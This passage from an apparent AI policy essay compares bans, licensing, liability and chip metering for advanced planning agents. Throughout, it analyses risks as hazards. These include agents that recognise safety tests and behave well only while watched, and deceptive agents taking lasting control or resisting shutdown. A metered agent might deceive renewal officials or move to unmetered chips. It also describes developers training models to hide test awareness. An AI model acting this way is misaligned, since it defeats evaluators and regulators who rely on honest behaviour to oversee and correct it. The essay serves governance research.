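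A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would raise the amount available by making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. If five companies with $50 billion each shared liability this way, that amount would rise to $250 billion, and the developer and its partners would together face an expected bill of $50 billion, or 5% of the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes proposals to make lawsuits easier to win by presuming that an AI system was defective unless its developer proves otherwise, which would be hard for the developer of an untestable agent. Neither reform would help much against an agent that had taken lasting control.

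Running costs favour liability because the legal system spends money only after somebody suffers harm, whereas inspectors draw salaries every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore considers lawsuits better suited to very improbable events. Lawsuits are still expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

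For planning agents, the saving is small compared with the possible harm. An authority might cost $100 million a year, about what the House draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The developer in the example imposes an expected harm of $1 billion a year, so the authority is worth its cost if it prevents more than a tenth of that harm. It might not prevent that much if it relied on tests the agents recognised.

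Together, the conditions favour regulation for catastrophes and liability for smaller harm. Weil, the law professor who proposed extra damages for warning accidents, disagrees about catastrophes. He argues that liability should lead because it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers don't bear the risks they create. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who consider lawsuits mostly a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil is right about the problem, but for a catastrophe his case depends on the extra damages, and a patient agent might never cause a warning accident.

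A legislature can combine a minimum standard with liability, which is usually the best policy in Shavell's model. The standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because liability induces the riskier companies to exceed it. But if companies expect to pay for too little of the harm, none of them exceeds the standard and liability adds nothing. Liability still works for a $2 million break-in by the purchasing agent, but not for a catastrophe.

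The model also assumes that the regulator knows a precaution that reduces the risk. A regulator could tell a factory to install a guard on a machine, but nobody knows what would make an advanced planner safe. One that can't specify a precaution can still forbid the agent or decide whether to approve it.

### Comparing a ban with a licence

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if no rule applies, and L its cost. A licence stops a share d of the dangerous agents, and a share e evade a ban. The ban costs society B, mostly in benefits that people miss, and the licence costs C. Then

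total cost of the ban = B + e × pL

total cost of the licence = C + (1 − d) × pL

The ban is better when its total is lower, which means

(1 − d − e) × pL > B − C

Suppose pL is $1 trillion, 30% of dangerous agents evade the ban, and the ban costs $300 billion more than the licence. If d is the share of dangerous agents the licence stops, the ban is better only if (0.7 − d) × $1 trillion > $300 billion, which means the licence stops fewer than 40% of them.

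To stop 40% of dangerous agents, the licensing authority has to refuse more than 40% of those it reviews, because a developer willing to ignore a ban would probably ignore a licensing law too. If 30% of dangerous agents never come before the authority, it has to refuse 57% of those that do (0.4 / 0.7).

The number of agents the authority refuses depends on whether they recognise its tests. In the earlier example, unsafe agents passed a test 10% of the time when they mistook it for a real situation and 95% of the time when they recognised it as a test. The table assumes the authority relies on one such test.

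| Unsafe agents that recognise the test | Refused, among those that apply | Stopped overall (d) | Better regime, and by how much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 63% | Licence, by $230 billion |
| 10% | 82% | 57% | Licence, by $170 billion |
| 50% | 48% | 33% | Ban, by $68 billion |
| All | 5% | 4% | Ban, by $365 billion |

The ban is the better choice once about 39% of unsafe agents recognise the test. This threshold can't be compared with the 41% to 51% of runs in which GPT-6 Astra mentioned a possible test to Apollo Research, because those runs don't show that the model was unsafe.

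An authority with a useless test could still stop more dangerous agents by refusing more applications. If it can't tell safe agents from dangerous ones, it might as well refuse a share k of them at random. Ignoring the cost of the examinations, and assuming that the public loses the same share of the benefits, the total cost is

k × B + [1 − k × (1 − e)] × pL

This changes at a constant rate as k rises, so the best policy is always either to refuse every agent or to approve every agent. Either a ban or no rule at all will therefore do at least as well as a licence based on a test that reveals nothing. Approving only some agents could make sense if the first few brought most of the benefits, but the authority would then be limiting the number of agents rather than selecting the safe ones.

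### How far to trust the numbers

The least certain number is p. If human extinction costs $80,000 trillion, as in the earlier calculation, an expected loss of $1 trillion corresponds to a chance of 1 in 80,000. Nobody can distinguish that from a chance ten times higher or lower, but the difference determines which regime is better. At 1 in 800,000, the licence is better even if it stops no dangerous agents, but at 1 in 8,000 it must stop more than 67% of them to be better than the ban, and it can stop at most 70%.

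The evasion figure is also uncertain. If half of the dangerous agents evaded the ban, the licence would have to stop only 20% to be the better choice. Evasion is likely to grow as training gets cheaper. The developers who evade a ban may also be the most careless, in which case their 30% of the agents could account for much more than 30% of the risk. An authority could measure d only by trying its tests on capable agents that it already knew to be dangerous.

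The formula also treats B as fixed, though a thirty-year ban causes far greater losses than a three-year one. An average loss gives no extra weight to irreparable harm, so someone who wants to keep future options open might prefer a ban even when the licence has the lower average loss.

The inequality is more useful for finding out why two people disagree. A supporter of licensing and a supporter of a ban may both accept that capable agents recognise tests. If one puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 8,000 and the other at 1 in 800,000, better information about tests won't resolve their disagreement.

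### Where bans and licences meet

If an authority sets a standard that nobody can meet, it refuses every application, and the licensing law is in effect a ban. It stops the same 70% of dangerous agents as an outright ban, the public loses the same benefits, and both sides of the inequality fall to about zero.

A ban with a route to approval, such as Cohen's, is also a kind of licence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the most capable systems should need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops them. According to the essay's website, nobody should build such systems until people can guarantee that they are secure. As long as nobody can give that guarantee, Cohen's ban and a strict licence would both keep the purchasing agent off the market.

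A ban and a licensing regime would still differ when challenged. Suppose the authority refuses a licence and the developer goes to court with a record of 200 clean tests. American courts can overturn an agency's decision that they find arbitrary, and the authority has no evidence that this particular agent is dangerous. The authority would depend on the law stating clearly that the developer must prove safety and that clean tests are not enough. Under a ban, the court would only decide whether the agent belongs to the forbidden class. The burden of proof would fall on anyone who wanted to lift the ban, who would have to persuade the legislature, or whoever the law puts in charge, that all or part of the class is safe.

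Licensing is also easier to weaken unnoticed than a ban. If each of 50 applications has a 2% chance of approval through error or pressure, the chance of at least one such approval is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Each such approval might look like an ordinary technical decision. Legislators would have to vote in public to weaken a statutory ban, although a single vote could legalise every agent in the class.

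Bans and licensing also differ in what happens when officials fail to act. A ban stays in force if officials are busy, short of money or unable to agree. A licensing law may treat a missed deadline as approval, so an overworked authority would let agents through by default. Legislators could avoid this by making a missed deadline count as refusal.

One clear advantage of licensing is that it gives a company more reason to pay for safety research. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on finding a way to verify one type of planner. With a licence, it can sell its agent while its rivals are still preparing their applications. If the discovery instead leads the government to lift a ban on the whole type, the rivals can start building at the same time without having paid for the research. Under a ban, governments would therefore probably have to fund much of the research themselves.

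### Combined schemes

Aguirre proposes that governments combine several regimes. They would track the computation used for AI, cap how much anyone may use to train or run a system, make the developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, and regulate systems in tiers by risk. The cap works as a ban on systems that exceed it. Below the cap, the strictest tier works as a licence, since developers must supply guarantees before they build.

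The tiers depend on three properties: autonomy, or how independently a system acts; generality, or how broad and adaptable it is; and intelligence, or how well it performs its tasks. Aguirre considers systems that combine all three the most dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares such tiers with the five-part American classification of drugs, in which the rules get stricter as the risk rises.

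Of the four systems compared earlier, the chess engine has only intelligence, and the chatbot has intelligence and generality but does nothing until a person writes to it. The coding agent plausibly has all three properties, so this scheme could cover it even though Cohen's ban did not. The purchasing agent is harder to classify. Its developer could call it a narrow tool because it only buys parts. An inspector could answer that it negotiates, reads contracts and uses software, and that it runs on a general model. This dispute doesn't arise under Cohen's definition, because a superhuman planner counts as dangerous however narrow its job is.

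Aguirre would also offer safe harbours, meaning protection from strict liability, to developers of more limited and controllable systems. The purchasing agent's developer might qualify by having the agent propose orders for a human buyer to approve. This incentive suits untestable agents well, because an inspector can check much of the design without relying on the agent's behaviour. Strict liability is less convincing, because it would apply to the systems most likely to cause harm that their developers can't pay for. Its main effect may be to make the safe harbours attractive.

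Keep the Future Human describes computer chips that could enforce such rules. A chip might connect only to chips on an approved list. It might also stop after a licensed amount of computation until it received new permission. If the purchasing agent used 10¹⁸ FLOP each morning, it would exhaust an allowance of 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in one working week, and the manufacturer would need about 50 renewals a year.

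A metered agent stops by itself when nobody renews its allowance, whereas an ordinary licence continues until somebody withdraws it. Withdrawal fails if the agent resists being switched off. But a metered agent would have a reason to deceive the official who grants renewals or to move to chips without a meter. The scheme would also need nearly all powerful chips to have meters, and older chips without them would stay in use for years.

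Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a lighter combination, in which governments would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified company would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The certifiers would examine the whole company, including its research practices and internal models, because a single model can change almost every week.

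This reward suits misuse much better than it suits harm that a planning agent causes on its own. The certified developer has a defence if a criminal uses the purchasing agent to defraud suppliers, but the protection doesn't seem to apply if the agent robs them on its own initiative. Fear of that outcome therefore gives the developer no extra reason to join. The companies with the riskiest projects could also stay out. A certifier could usefully check security and reporting, but it would have no better test of the agent than a public authority would.

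### Evidence first

Some policy researchers oppose settling on strict rules while experts still disagree about the danger. They point to strong evidence that criminals already use AI for scams, but only partial evidence that people could lose control of AI. They think policy should first produce better evidence. Governments would encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from lawsuits when they probe a model in good faith.

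Supporters of the evidence-first approach warn against using it as an excuse to do nothing, citing tobacco companies, which used inconclusive studies to delay rules for years. They also recommend agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger which response, so that people who make different predictions can support the same law. For example, a legislature could decide now to ban a class of planners if independent testers found that more than 39% of unsafe agents recognised their tests.

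A strong reason to favour this approach is that the choice between a ban and a licence depends heavily on p, which is little more than a guess. Governments would need disclosure and incident reports under any regime, and both cost far less than a ban. Evidence about how agents form goals could justify a narrower ban or show that no ban is necessary.

Its weakness is that some of the missing evidence may be impossible to collect safely. A government that regulates only after seeing evidence of danger would treat a patient, deceptive agent as safe. Even the 39% trigger would need careful design, because researchers would first have to identify the unsafe agents, and a developer could train its model to stop mentioning tests that it still recognised.

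Legislators could reduce this problem by deciding what happens if researchers never produce the evidence. They could allow planning agents below a certain level of capability while researchers study them, and forbid more capable ones until researchers answer a specific question, such as whether a method for examining a model's internals still works as models improve. Without such a limit, a developer could build a more capable agent while the research was still inconclusive.
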